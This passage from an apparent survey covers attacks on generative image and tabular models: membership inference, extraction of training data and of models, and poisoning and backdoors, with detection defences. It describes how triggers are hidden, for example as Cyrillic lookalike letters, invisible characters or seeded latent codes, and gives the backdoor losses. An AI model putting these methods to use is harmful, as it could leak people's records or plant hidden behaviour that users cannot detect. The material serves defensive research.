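Scassola and colleagues propose ReMIA as a replacement. The owner sets aside two groups of records, $T_1$ and $T_2$, and trains the generator once on each, optionally adding the same other records to both. The owner then trains a classifier to tell the two resulting synthetic tables apart, continuing well past the point of overfitting, until its AUC on the synthetic rows reaches 0.99. Finally, the owner tests whether the classifier can tell the real records in $T_1$ from those in $T_2$. If it can, the synthetic tables contain information about the particular people whose records trained the generator.

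ReMIA needs two training runs instead of 1,200, and at most one training set's worth of extra data. Scassola and colleagues tested it on a deliberately leaky generator that copies a fraction $p$ of its training records and fills the rest of the table with other real records. The best possible AUC against this generator is $(1+p)/2$, or 0.6 when it copies a fifth of the records, and ReMIA's AUC stayed close to this maximum as $p$ varied.

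ReMIA, proposed as a stand-in for the strongest attacks, matches only some of them well. Across generators and datasets, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with DOMIAS and 0.64 with shadow models aimed at a typical record, but only 0.17 with shadow models aimed at an outlier. For one generator with a very weak differential privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon = 1000$), ReMIA scored 0.607 and the outlier attack scored 0.803. An owner who relies on ReMIA could therefore miss the person at greatest risk.

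Scassola and colleagues also disagree with Stadler and colleagues about whether synthetic data is worth using. They found that some generators balanced privacy and realism better than adding noise to the original table did, but every generator without a significant privacy risk produced poor data. They work for Aindo, which sells a synthetic data generator and included it in the tests, so independent confirmation would be useful.

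### The MIDST competition

The largest recent test of membership inference on tabular data involved diffusion models. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI institute, ran between December 2024 and February 2025. It drew 71 participants and more than 700 submissions. The target models were trained on samples of a Czech bank's records, and entrants had to identify which transactions were in each training set.

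The organisers supplied 30 shadow models of each type and revealed their training sets so that entrants could develop attacks. They withheld the answers for 20 more models during development and for another 20 in the final round. The score was the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, so guessing would score 10 per cent.

| Data | Access | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
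| Single table | Model and synthetic data | 46% | 39% |
| Single table | Synthetic data only | 25% | 22% |
| Several linked tables | Model and synthetic data | 35% | none clearly above guessing |
| Several linked tables | Synthetic data only | 23% | 20% |

The team Tartan Federer won all four tracks. To attack the models, it trained a classifier on the denoiser's losses at different noise levels and with different random noise. The runner-up on synthetic data from single tables combined shadow models, DOMIAS and distances to the synthetic rows.

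These leaks are real, but the 10 per cent false-positive rate favours the attacker. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 candidates are members. An attack with a true-positive rate of 25 per cent would identify 25 of the 100 members and wrongly flag 990 other people. Entrants also knew the type of model and had shadow models trained on data from the same bank, which an outsider might not have.

Most entrants attacked TabDDPM, the same model that showed no leak in Scassola and colleagues' census test. The datasets, training sizes and attacks all differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a generator can show no leak in one setting and still leak in another. Shafieinejad and colleagues didn't test GANs or VAEs, and they say it is unclear whether the leaks are specific to diffusion models.

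### Images from pre-training

Large image generators are trained on each picture far fewer times than a small hospital model is trained on each patient's data, so membership is harder to infer. Many attacks on diffusion models looked strong because the researchers had fine-tuned the model on a small set of images. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, instead tested images from the original training data of several Stable Diffusion versions.

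The SD-MIA attack rewrites a picture's caption in many ways, generates images from each version and measures how similar the closest results are to the original picture. It then subtracts the similarity obtained with the unaltered caption, which calibrates the score without a reference model. The idea is that the model associates a training picture with a range of similar captions, so rewording reduces the similarity less for training pictures than for others.

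SD-MIA reached an AUC of about 0.66 on Stable Diffusion 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5, and 0.67 on version 3.5. Attacks based on the denoiser's loss reached at most 0.54. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, SD-MIA identified 14 to 18 per cent of members. For sets of 30 images, its AUC rose above 0.95, so the attack is much better suited to a dispute over a collection than over one picture.

Qi and colleagues also report success on DALL·E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, but that evidence is weaker. They took the members from LAION-2B, a public collection of web images, and the non-members from photographs posted on Flickr after January 2025. The companies haven't published their training sets, so outsiders can't confirm that the LAION-2B images were in them. The attack could also be detecting differences between the two collections, though Qi and colleagues filtered the images to make them similar.

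### Who is most exposed

In tabular data, unusual people generally face the greatest risk. Scassola and colleagues compared a typical record with an outlier, the record farthest on average from its nearest neighbours. With SynthPop, the shadow-model attack had an AUC of 0.79 on the outlier and 0.67 on the typical record. BayNet exposed everyone, so the attack did almost equally well on both records.

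Being an outlier is a useful but incomplete warning sign, since van den Burg and Williams found that the records VAEs memorised most heavily weren't always outliers. In *Mace*, Xu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020) propose estimating each person's risk separately, so that the owner can remove the most exposed records and retrain. That may help, but removing the oldest patient, for example, makes the next oldest the new outlier, so the owner has to measure the risk again.

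People who contribute many records are also more exposed, as Liu's groups show. Chen and colleagues found a related effect when they put all of a person's photographs into the training set instead of choosing photographs at random. The AUC of their uncalibrated white-box attack on the Progressive GAN rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Testing one photograph at a time would therefore understate the risk to such a person.

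### What European regulators ask

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed such attacks in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood is insignificant that anyone could extract that data from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The assessment must consider all means that the developer or someone else is reasonably likely to use.

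The opinion lists membership inference among the attacks that a developer's tests can cover, along with attribute inference, model inversion and the reconstruction or regurgitation of training data. Under the opinion, regulators should decide case by case, considering how broad, frequent and thorough the tests were. There is no passing score, and a successful test counts as evidence of resistance only to the attacks the developer tried.

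A good DCR result would be weak evidence under that standard. A developer who publishes a VAE's decoder would need to test attacks that use its parameters, because an attack using only samples could score 0.54 where a white-box attack scores 0.94. The tests would also need to target outliers and people with several records, because an average can hide their exposure.

The opinion is about models, but an owner who releases only a synthetic table faces a similar question, because synthetic rows may still leak information about individuals. According to Scassola and colleagues' summary of the EU's data protection rules, information leaks if someone can single out a person's record, link records about the same person, or deduce a sensitive fact from other facts.

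## Recovering training records and copying the model

Data extraction goes further than membership inference because the attacker starts with no candidate record and searches the model's output for copies of training data. In 2021, Sun and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered training data from a GAN or a VAE.

Nasr and colleagues call a training image $x$ extractable if an efficient procedure that never receives $x$ can produce an image $\hat{x}$ with

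$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat{x}_i - x_i)^2} \le \delta$$

where $d$ is the number of pixel values and $\delta$ sets how close a copy has to be.

They attacked Stable Diffusion with the captions of the 350,000 images repeated most often in its training data, generating 500 pictures from each caption. Different random noise should give different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. This search found 94 training images within $\delta = 0.15$, and they recognised 13 more by eye. More than half of the extracted images were photographs of identifiable people. Google's Imagen, a larger model, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 images they tried. It also reproduced 3 of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training data, so an image doesn't always have to be repeated to be extracted.

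### Counting copies on CIFAR-10

To compare designs, Nasr and colleagues used models trained on CIFAR-10. Its 50,000 training images are public, so the researchers could compare every generated image with the whole training set. This measures how much a model copies, but a real attacker couldn't make that comparison and would need a membership score to identify the copies.

Plain pixel distance didn't work as a test for copying. With a strict limit of 0.05, nearly all the images flagged as copies were blue skies and green landscapes, which resemble one another whether or not the model has memorised them. Nasr and colleagues instead divided the distance to the nearest training image by half the average distance to the 50 nearest. Suppose a generated sky is 0.06 from its nearest training image and 0.065 from the 50 nearest on average. Its score is about 1.8. A generated car at 0.07 from one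 training image and 0.2 from the rest scores 0.7, so it looks more like a copy despite the larger distance.

The table shows how many different training images each published model reproduced in about a million samples.

| Model | Type | Training images copied | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
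| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

The best GAN and the best diffusion model have the same FID, but the diffusion model copied twice as many training images, so image quality can't explain the whole difference. Nasr and colleagues conclude that better models memorise more. The GAN results support this only weakly, since DiffBigGAN has the second-best FID among them but copied the second-fewest images.

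Even the worst model reproduced only 0.6 per cent of its training set. At StyleGAN-ADA's rate, 10,000 samples would contain one or two copied images if each copied image appeared once. Such low rates may be why *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) said that earlier studies of GANs had found no copying.

Some early GANs instead repeated their own outputs. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) describes a test based on the birthday paradox. If a generator can produce $N$ equally likely images, a batch of roughly $\sqrt{N}$ has an even chance of containing two alike. With DCGAN trained on celebrity faces, 400 samples were enough, which implies fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, though the generator wasn't simply returning its training photographs.

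### Different models memorise the same images

In a further experiment, Nasr and colleagues compared 1,280 images that their own diffusion models had memorised with 361 that a StyleGAN had memorised. The two lists shared 244 images. If each kind of model had memorised images at random, the expected overlap would be

$$\frac{1{,}280 \times 361}{50{,}000} \approx 9$$

or roughly the 10 that they report. About two thirds of the images the GAN memorised were also on the diffusion models' list.

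The distance measure could produce some of this overlap, because it misses copies of common scenes such as blue skies and so limits both lists to more distinctive pictures. But it can't explain much of the overlap, because chance alone would give 244 shared images only if the measure could detect copies of only about 1,900 of the 50,000. Repeated images don't explain everything either, since a diffusion model retrained without near-duplicates still copied 986 images.

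The training data therefore seems to strongly influence which records leak, while the model's design affects how many do. An owner who replaces a diffusion model with a GAN may expose fewer people, but many will probably be the same ones.

### Does it help that the generator never sees the data?

Nasr and colleagues suggest that GANs copy less because the generator learns only through the discriminator's gradients. Akbar, Wang and Eklund (2023) give the same explanation in *Beware of Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Medical Images*. They trained StyleGAN and a diffusion model on slices of brain scans and on chest X-rays, then generated 1,000 images from each and found the training image that correlated best with each generated image. A correlation of 1 means that two images are identical apart from brightness and contrast.

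| Training data | Diffusion, average highest correlation | StyleGAN, average highest correlation | Diffusion FID | StyleGAN FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, 313 people | 0.985 | 0.930 | 16 | 45 |
| Brain MRI, 1,195 people | 0.957 | 0.919 | 28 | 25 |
| X-rays, 1,300 images | 0.879 | 0.838 | 57 | 55 |
| X-rays, 5,216 images | 0.853 | 0.844 | 54 | 33 |

On the smaller brain dataset, StyleGAN's images might have been further from the training data because they were worse. In the other three rows, StyleGAN had the better FID and its images were still further from the training data. Model size doesn't explain the result, because StyleGAN had more parameters in total than the diffusion model. But on the larger X-ray set the difference was only 0.01, and the brain correlations are high partly because neighbouring slices of one brain look alike.

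If training directly on the records causes copying, other models trained this way should copy too. Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*. This model combines a VQ-VAE, a VAE whose latent codes come from a fixed list, with a transformer that learns to produce new sequences of codes. The table shows the percentage of training scans that each model reproduced when it generated as many scans as it had trained on. MedDiff and MONAI are latent diffusion models.

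| Training scans | MedDiff | MONAI | VQ-VAE and transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart CT, 242 | 43.8 | 40.5 | 49.6 |
| Knee MRI, 904 | 40.2 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Brain MRI, 1,000 | 24.8 | 30.8 | 40.2 |

By this measure, the VQ-VAE system memorised more of the training data than either diffusion model on all three datasets. This seems to conflict with Dar and colleagues' conclusion that latent diffusion is more susceptible, but the explanation about direct contact predicts it. A diffusion model trained on 10,000 X-rays reproduced 32.6 per cent of them. A projected GAN reproduced essentially none, although radiologists gave its images similar ratings to the diffusion model's. The VQ-VAE system also made no copies of the X-rays, but its images were poor. The GAN that Dar and colleagues trained on the 3D scans also produced poor images, so it is little use for the comparison.

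These percentages are far higher than on CIFAR-10, partly because the definition of memorisation is looser. Dar and colleagues compared compact descriptions of the scans, produced by a neural network trained to keep them similar when a scan is rotated or flipped. They measured the distance from each training scan to the nearest unseen real scan, and set a threshold that 95 per cent of these distances exceeded. They counted a training scan as memorised if its nearest synthetic scan was closer than this threshold. Even a model that copied nothing would therefore appear to memorise about 5 per cent of the training scans. When a person checked 100 pairs for each model and dataset, the method had wrongly flagged between 5 and 15 per cent of the novel scans.

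The explanation is plausible and has support from outside diffusion models. But it describes only a tendency, since the GANs trained on CIFAR-10 copied dozens of images that their generators had never received.

### When diffusion models start to copy

Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, start from a result that makes it surprising that diffusion models ever produce anything new. For a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the network that minimises the training loss perfectly estimates the clean image behind a noisy one, $x_t$, as a weighted average of the training images:

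$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n x_n, \qquad w_n = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_t - \alpha_t x_n\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} \exp\left(-\|x_t - \alpha_t x_m\|^2 / 2\sigma_t^2\right)}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the factor by which the image has shrunk and $\sigma_t$ is the amount of noise. Take the five ages from the earlier example (21, 34, 35, 58 and 90), a noisy value of 40 and $\alpha_t = 1$. With $\sigma_t = 20$, the estimate is 37.4, a weighted average of several ages. With $\sigma_t = 1$, almost all the weight falls on the nearest record and the estimate is 35.0. As the noise disappears, the perfect network always ends on a training record.

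Real networks avoid this when they can't fit the perfect solution. Gu and colleagues trained EDM, a diffusion model, on different amounts of CIFAR-10, and counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. With all 50,000 images, they found no copies among 10,000 outputs. With 1,000 images and ten times the usual training, over 90 per cent of outputs were copies. Widening the network raised the number of images it could memorise this thoroughly from about 1,000 to 5,000. Making it deeper increased memorisation at first and then reduced it.

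When they attached random labels to the 50,000 images, more than 65 per cent of the outputs became copies. A likely reason is that each label marks out a small group of images, which the network can memorise as it would a small dataset.

This may help explain why Stable Diffusion copies. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* found no significant copying in a latent diffusion model that was trained on ImageNet and is similar to Stable Diffusion in size and training method. The paper suggests that Stable Diffusion differs because its training uses captions, repeats some images far more than others, and runs long enough to overfit to those images. Repetition matters only if it is uneven, because repeating every image 1,000 times without changing the number of updates would produce the same model.

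Memorisation also depends on how long the model trains. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent theory and experiments in which a model first learns to produce good images and later gradually starts copying its training data. An owner who stops training between these two phases gets good images with less memorisation.

It is less clear that small training sets make GANs copy. Akbar and colleagues' StyleGAN stayed closer to its training data on the smaller brain dataset, but the difference on X-rays was slightly in the opposite direction. In *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), GANs trained on fewer artificial data points produced samples further from the training set. These GANs also did worse on every other measure, so their samples were probably further away because they had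 learned less overall.

### Steering the model towards its training data

Generating images at random and filtering them is slow. *MGE* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a membership attack to guide the diffusion model while it generates. At 12 of the 100 denoising steps, the program quickly estimates the finished picture and computes a membership score from the denoiser's error. It then follows the score's gradient to make the picture look more like a member of the training set. Halfway through, it turns each unfinished picture into four copies and completes them with different noise.

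On CIFAR-10, this recovered 141 training images from 131,072 samples, compared with 55 for generating and filtering. It also did better on a dataset of faces (23 against 4) and on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (27 against 7, from 250,000 samples). The attacker needs white-box access, which anyone has if the weights are public.

In its simplest form, the guidance recovered only 18 images, because it produced pictures that scored as training images without being copies. The attackers were in effect running an evasion attack on their own classifier. To prevent this, they averaged the gradient over four altered versions of the picture, with changes such as a shifted position or a missing patch.

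The size of the improvement on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. Four branches gave 141 images, but one, two and eight gave 73, 60 and 65, not far above the 55 from filtering. The consistent gains on other datasets are better evidence that guidance works.

Finding no copies in a modest sample gives owners only weak reassurance. Gu and colleagues found none in 10,000 outputs of EDM on CIFAR-10, but Mei and colleagues tested an EDM model on the same dataset and found 22 copied images with ordinary generation and 46 with guidance, in 131,072 samples.

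### Auditing medical generators

Hospitals need to find copies even when the generator has rotated, blurred or slightly distorted them. Scardace and colleagues built DeepSSIM++ to do this. They trained a neural network to turn each brain scan into a list of 256 numbers, so that the similarity between two lists matches SSIM, a standard measure of structural similarity. Computing SSIM directly requires aligning every pair of scans, which would be far too slow for the 144.5 million pairs in their study.

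To get enough copies to test DeepSSIM++ on, the researchers trained a latent diffusion model in ways that encourage memorisation, using repeated images, long training and a unique caption for every scan. Three people then sorted 8,780 pairs into exact duplicates, near-duplicates and unrelated scans. On a score that weights the three categories equally, DeepSSIM++ beat existing measures by an average of 33 percentage points on aligned scans and 46 on distorted ones. The test pairs were new to the network but came from the same pool of scans as the training pairs, so the improvement might be smaller at a hospital with different scanners.

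The right way to compare images also depends on the kind of scan. In *RELICT-NI*, a study of synthetic brain images, raters visually classified 90 per cent of generated CT scans as replicas but only 10 per cent of MR angiograms, which show blood vessels. Comparing whole images worked well for the CT scans, but comparing vessel outlines worked better for the angiograms, where the resemblance lay in how the vessels branched. An audit that compares only pixels could miss a patient's distinctive anatomy.

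### Copying the model itself

An attacker may want the model more than its training data, since training a good generator takes a lot of data and computation. Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, collected a target GAN's output and trained a new GAN on it as if it were real data. Hayes and colleagues did the same to obtain a substitute discriminator, whereas the attacker in Hu and Pang's work keeps the generator.

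A copy can succeed in two ways. Accuracy extraction aims to match the target generator, and fidelity extraction aims to match the real data that the target learned from:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{FID}(\tilde{p}_g, p_g), \qquad \text{fidelity} = \text{FID}(\tilde{p}_g, p_{\text{data}})$$

where $\tilde{p}_g$ is the copy's distribution and $p_g$ the target's. Lower is better for both.

Accuracy extraction was easy. A Progressive GAN reached an accuracy of 1.02 after training on 50,000 images generated by another Progressive GAN, which had been trained on about 200,000 celebrity faces. The 50,000 images would cost $75 at the price Hayes and colleagues assumed. The attacker didn't need to know the prior for the latent codes, and uniform random codes worked as well as Gaussian ones.

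Fidelity was harder. The target's own FID to the real faces was 3.40, and no copy got below that.

| Attacker's training data | Fidelity, Progressive GAN copy | Fidelity, SNGAN copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 generated images | 4.93 | 9.29 |
| 70,000 generated images | 4.65 | 8.38 |
| 90,000 generated images | 4.44 | 7.38 |
| 50,000 generated, plus 10% of the real data | 4.54 | 8.16 |
| 50,000 generated, plus 30% of the real data | 3.78 | 6.59 |

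More queries brought diminishing returns for the Progressive GAN copy because they only show the attacker more of the target's output, including its mistakes. Hu and Pang sorted the faces into 30 groups and found that the target produced too few of the rare ones, and the copy produced fewer still. The attacker can correct this with real photographs or with the target's discriminator, which helps select the more realistic samples. Diminishing returns aren't universal, since SNGAN, a weaker design, was still improving steadily at 90,000 images.

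A stolen generator can also be retrained for other work. Hu and Pang copied a StyleGAN that generates bedrooms and retrained the copy on classrooms, which gave an FID of 16.5, against 20.3 when they trained from scratch. They didn't test whether starting from a freely available model would have worked as well.

### Defences against copying

Hu and Pang found that limiting queries was fairly effective, since an SNGAN copy trained on only 10,000 images scored above 10 on both measures. But several customers can pool their images, and an owner who has published a large synthetic dataset can't limit how many of those images an attacker uses.

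Their other defences aim to worsen the copy's fidelity. One replaces the customer's latent codes with points on the line between two of them. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussian codes, each number in the mixture $(1-t)z_1 + t z_2$ has variance

$$(1-t)^2 + t^2$$

which falls to ½ at the midpoint. The mixed codes are shorter than normal ones and the resulting faces resemble one another, so the attacker sees a distorted sample of what the generator can do. A second version moves a code along directions that change one visible property, such as age or hairstyle. The remaining defences alter the finished picture with random noise, adversarial noise, blurring or JPEG compression.

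All the defenses weakened the attack, but only random noise and the version that changes visible properties kept working steadily as the number of queries grew. Both make the service worse for honest customers, who get grainy pictures or many variations on one face. Hu and Pang concede that an attacker could remove the noise, but they didn't test this. By 2026, Pleimling and colleagues had shown that ordinary image models can remove changes designed far more carefully than this noise.

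Hu and Pang suggested watermarks as future work but didn't test any. A watermark could help an owner prove copying afterwards if it carried over into the stolen model's output, but it wouldn't prevent the copying. An attacker could try to remove the watermark from the collected images before training on them.

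## Poisoning and backdoors, and how they are detected

Sun and colleagues describe three kinds of poisoning attack. In data injection, the attacker only adds records to the training set. In data manipulation, the attacker alters existing records, and in logic corruption, the attacker changes the training program, for example its loss function. Injection is the easiest for an outsider, but in 2021 Sun and colleagues knew of no study that had tried it on a generative model.

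### Why a generator shows its poison

Suppose a developer has 50,000 photographs of faces and an attacker slips in 1,000 pictures of stop signs. A GAN that learns this training set faithfully learns the mixture

$$p_g(x) = \frac{50{,}000}{51{,}000}\, p_{\text{faces}}(x) + \frac{1{,}000}{51{,}000}\, p_{\text{signs}}(x)$$

so about 2 per cent of its ordinary samples show a stop sign. A developer who looks at 100 samples has an 86 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

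The same number of poisoned records can stay hidden in a classifier. An attacker might paste a small yellow square onto 1,000 pandas and label them "gibbon". A classifier learns the probability of a label given a picture, so the poison mainly changes its answers for pictures with a yellow square. Ordinary test pictures don't have one, so the classifier still passes its tests. A GAN that receives only random codes learns how often each kind of picture occurs, including the attacker's stop signs. The attacker can't use the data to tie the stop signs to a secret latent code, because the training program draws codes at random and never pairs them with particular records.

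In *The Devil is in the GAN*, Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021) found plain data poisoning a poor way to hide a backdoor. The poison had to make up at least 10 per cent of the training set before the GAN reproduced it reasonably well. At that share, a faithful generator would show it in one sample out of ten, and the poison also made training unstable. The 2 per cent in the example may therefore be too high for a real GAN, which can neglect small groups in its data, as Hu and Pang saw with rare faces. Poison rare enough to escape notice may also be too rare for the GAN to learn.

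To hide a backdoor, an attacker needs an input that can carry the trigger. Some generative models take a picture or a prompt, which works much like a classifier's input. If a model takes only a latent code, the attacker has to interfere with training itself.

### A trigger in the input picture

Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Trojan Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, attacked models that remove raindrops or snow from a self-driving car's camera pictures. Such a model learns from pairs of pictures, one rainy and the other a clean version of it. As Sun and colleagues describe it, Ding's team added a red traffic light at a random place in the rainy picture and a green one at the same place in the clean picture. The trained model still removed the rain, but it also turned red lights green.

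To make this a backdoor, the attacker uses two kinds of altered pair. In one, the rainy picture contains a red light and a trigger, and the clean picture has a green light. In the other, there is no trigger and the light is red in both pictures. The model learns to change the light only when the trigger is present, so a test drive without the trigger would not reveal the backdoor. Sun and colleagues give no success rates for the attack.

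Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) used a similar trigger in *BAAAN*, which covers both autoencoders and GANs. Their autoencoder reconstructs ordinary pictures normally but returns the attacker's target when the picture has a coloured square in its top-left corner. In some training batches, the training code adds the square and replaces the usual reconstruction loss with one that compares the output to the target, leaving the dataset itself unchanged.

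### A trigger in the latent code

For GANs, BAAAN's trigger is an impossible value in the latent code, such as −100 as the last number. A standard Gaussian practically never produces that, so honest users won't set off the backdoor by accident. The attacker trains the generator against two discriminators. The usual one, $D$, compares its samples with the real data, and a second, $D_b$, compares its samples with the attacker's target data. The generator tries to raise

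$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(G(z))\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log D_b(G(z_b))\big]$$

where $z$ is an ordinary code and $z_b$ is one with the trigger. The target data never reach $D$, so they don't leak into ordinary samples as they would with plain poisoning. But the attacker has to run the whole GAN training, which Rawat and colleagues consider delicate and expensive.

Their own attacks drop the second discriminator. They pick a trigger code $z^*$ and a target picture $x^*$, and minimise

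$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stealth}} + \lambda\,\|G^*(z^*) - x^*\|^2$$

where $G^*$ is the backdoored generator. The second term pulls the output for the trigger towards the target, and the first keeps everything else normal. They tried three versions:

- TrAIL trains a generator from scratch and uses the ordinary training loss as the stealth term. It needs the training data.
- ReD starts from somebody else's finished generator $G$ and retrains it. The stealth term is $\mathbb{E}\|G^*(z) - G(z)\|^2$, which keeps its output for random codes close to the original's. It needs no training data.
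- ReX uses the same loss as ReD but freezes the original parameters, adds extra neurons beside them and trains only those.

Rawat and colleagues used a cartoon devil's face as the target because a model of digits or everyday objects would never generate one. All three attacks reproduced it closely and barely reduced the quality of ordinary samples. On CIFAR-10, the clean GAN had an FID of 51.4, and the attacked versions scored 51.5 with ReD, 51.6 with ReX, 53.6 with TrAIL and 54.3 with BAAAN. The attacks also worked on a VAE's decoder with only 195,000 parameters, so a backdoor doesn't need a large network.

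The trigger in these tests was an ordinary random code, which would pass any statistical check on the latent code. ReD and ReX also worked with a code of all zeros or all hundreds, but TrAIL worked less well. With the all-zero code on MNIST, its FID rose from about 8 to 278, which means the attack ruined the ordinary digits.

An attacker can also train a generator to produce a second, unrelated kind of image when it receives a trigger. Rawat and colleagues made a digit GAN produce pictures of clothes whenever the first 50 of its 100 latent values were zero. Their ReD attack produced better pictures of clothes than their ReX attack (an FID of 0.97, against 3.67), but ReX kept the digits closer to the originals.

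### Downloaded generators

Few organisations can train a large generator themselves. StyleGAN took more than 41 days to train on one Tesla V100 graphics card, so a company that wants a generator like it will probably download one. Rawat and colleagues added a backdoor to the published model in less than a day on the same kind of card.

The backdoor exploits the way StyleGAN copies its intermediate code to 18 places in the network that draws the picture. If the copies are allowed to differ, that network can draw many things besides faces, so the researchers first searched for 18 codes that produce a stop sign. They then replaced the copying step with a trainable layer that outputs those codes for the trigger and the usual identical copies for everything else. The layer made the model 18 per cent larger. The stop sign was recognisable but visibly flawed, and pixels in ordinary faces changed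 by just over 2 per cent on average.

Rawat and colleagues also used this approach on sound, making a WaveGAN trained on Bach piano music produce a drum sound when it received any of ten trigger codes. ReX barely changed the ordinary piano output, with an average squared distortion of 1.4, compared with 3,029 for ReD.

The attacker may not need to control the victim's latent codes. Rawat and colleagues point out that model suppliers often publish example code with a fixed random seed. An attacker could choose the trigger to be, say, the fortieth code from that seed, and anyone who runs the example would eventually generate the target.

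They also argue that a backdoor can do damage even if it is never triggered. If a company has used a generator to create training data for its products and then learns that the generator could have produced illegal images, it may have to prove that none got into the data or withdraw the products. The backdoor's target output could also be real personal records, hidden in a generator that is supposed to produce anonymous ones.

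### Backdoors in diffusion models

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) introduced BadDiffusion, a backdoor triggered by a pattern in the starting noise. *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) credits it as the first successful backdoor in a diffusion model that takes no prompt. With VillanDiffusion, Chou, Chen and Ho extended the method to models with prompts and showed that the backdoor still works after a change of sampler or noise schedule.

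*BadRSSD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used BadDiffusion as a baseline, which succeeded 71 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the training samples were poisoned and 93 per cent when half were. The paper's own attack targets a diffusion model that cleans up a noisy input picture, and its trigger is a small patch in the corner. Even with half the samples poisoned, the FID of the model's ordinary output rose only from 37.9 to 41.5. The model can keep its ordinary and backdoored behaviour separate because it receives an input picture. An unconditional generator that learned the same mixture would show the target in half its samples.

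Prompts give attackers many more places to hide a trigger. BadT2I can use an invisible character or the sentence "I like this photo," and Rickrolling can use a Cyrillic "о", which looks identical to the Latin letter. EvilEdit needs no training data because it edits a few of the parameters that link words to parts of the picture. In one example, the edited model draws a zebra when someone asks for a "beautiful dog". MasqLoRA, from 2026, hides the backdoor in a LoRA, a small add-on file that users download to give a model a new style or subject, so checking the main model would not reveal it.

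### Poisoned pictures on the web

In most of these cases, the attacker trains or edits the model. Someone who can only publish pictures online has less control, but text-to-image developers collect training data from the web, and captions make simply injecting poisoned images more effective.

Nightshade, which Shan, Ding and colleagues released in 2023, adds faint changes to pictures so that a model trained on them learns the wrong meaning for a word. The pictures may still look like dogs to a person, but the model learns to associate "dog" with cats. Fewer than 100 such pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for a prompt.

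Nightshade can work with so few poisoned pictures because a text-to-image model learns the distribution of pictures given a caption. A hundred pictures are 0.00001 per cent of a billion, but if only 900 clean pictures mention a particular word, a hundred poisoned ones make up 10 per cent of the pictures for that word, the same share that Rawat and colleagues needed. The result also doesn't need to be hidden, since Nightshade is meant to make training on artists' work without permission more costly.

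*Silent Branding Attack* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) exploits a generator's tendency to reproduce its training data. The attacker edits a logo into many training pictures, and the trained model adds the logo to its own pictures even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so the attack needs no trigger. The attack can escape notice because a small logo on a mug looks natural, unlike a stop sign among faces.

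So simple injection can work on generative models, at least those that take captions. The main evidence on GANs without such input is still that Rawat and colleagues tried simple injection and failed.

### Why two defences built for classifiers failed

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them, and then briefly retrains the model on clean data. Ding's team tried it on their traffic-light attack. Sun and colleagues report that it made the model worse at its normal task and didn't stop the backdoor from changing the lights. A likely reason is that the model uses the same neurons to draw green lights with or without a trigger, so those neurons are also active on clean images.

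Activation clustering records the activity in one of the network's inner layers for many inputs and looks for two groups. In a poisoned classifier, a real gibbon and a panda with a yellow square get the same label for different reasons, which can show up as two clusters. Ding's team found that poisoned and normal inputs were hard to tell apart in an image-to-image model, even with equal numbers of each. This may be because the model has to carry the whole street scene through its layers, and the trigger is a small part of it. The recordings also take up 40 GB for 800 pairs of pictures.

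Rawat and colleagues had more success with pruning on small GANs trained on MNIST. When they removed half the activations after the first layer, the trigger no longer produced a clean devil's face in the models attacked with TrAIL, ReD or ReX, and ordinary digits changed little. The backdoor planted with BAAAN survived. These results are compatible with Ding's, because a devil's face has little in common with a digit and may depend on neurons that digits hardly use.

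Rawat and colleagues also trained a fresh generator to imitate the suspect one on random codes. The copy almost never encounters the trigger, so it doesn't learn the backdoor. This worked against all four attacks, but it caused some distortion in ordinary digits. The defender in effect extracts a copy of their own model, and the method should also work when the backdoor is in a separate part of the program. They warn that it may be impractical for a model as large as StyleGAN.

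### Inspecting outputs and weights

The simplest check is to generate many samples and look for strange ones. Rawat and colleagues prove that this could in theory expose a backdoor whose trigger is a code that random sampling could produce. A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so codes very close to the trigger must also give abnormal pictures, and a random draw has some chance of picking one of them.

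A random code can have a tiny chance of landing in the abnormal region. If that region is as large as the set of all codes whose 128 numbers are all positive, the probability is $2^{-128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-39}$.
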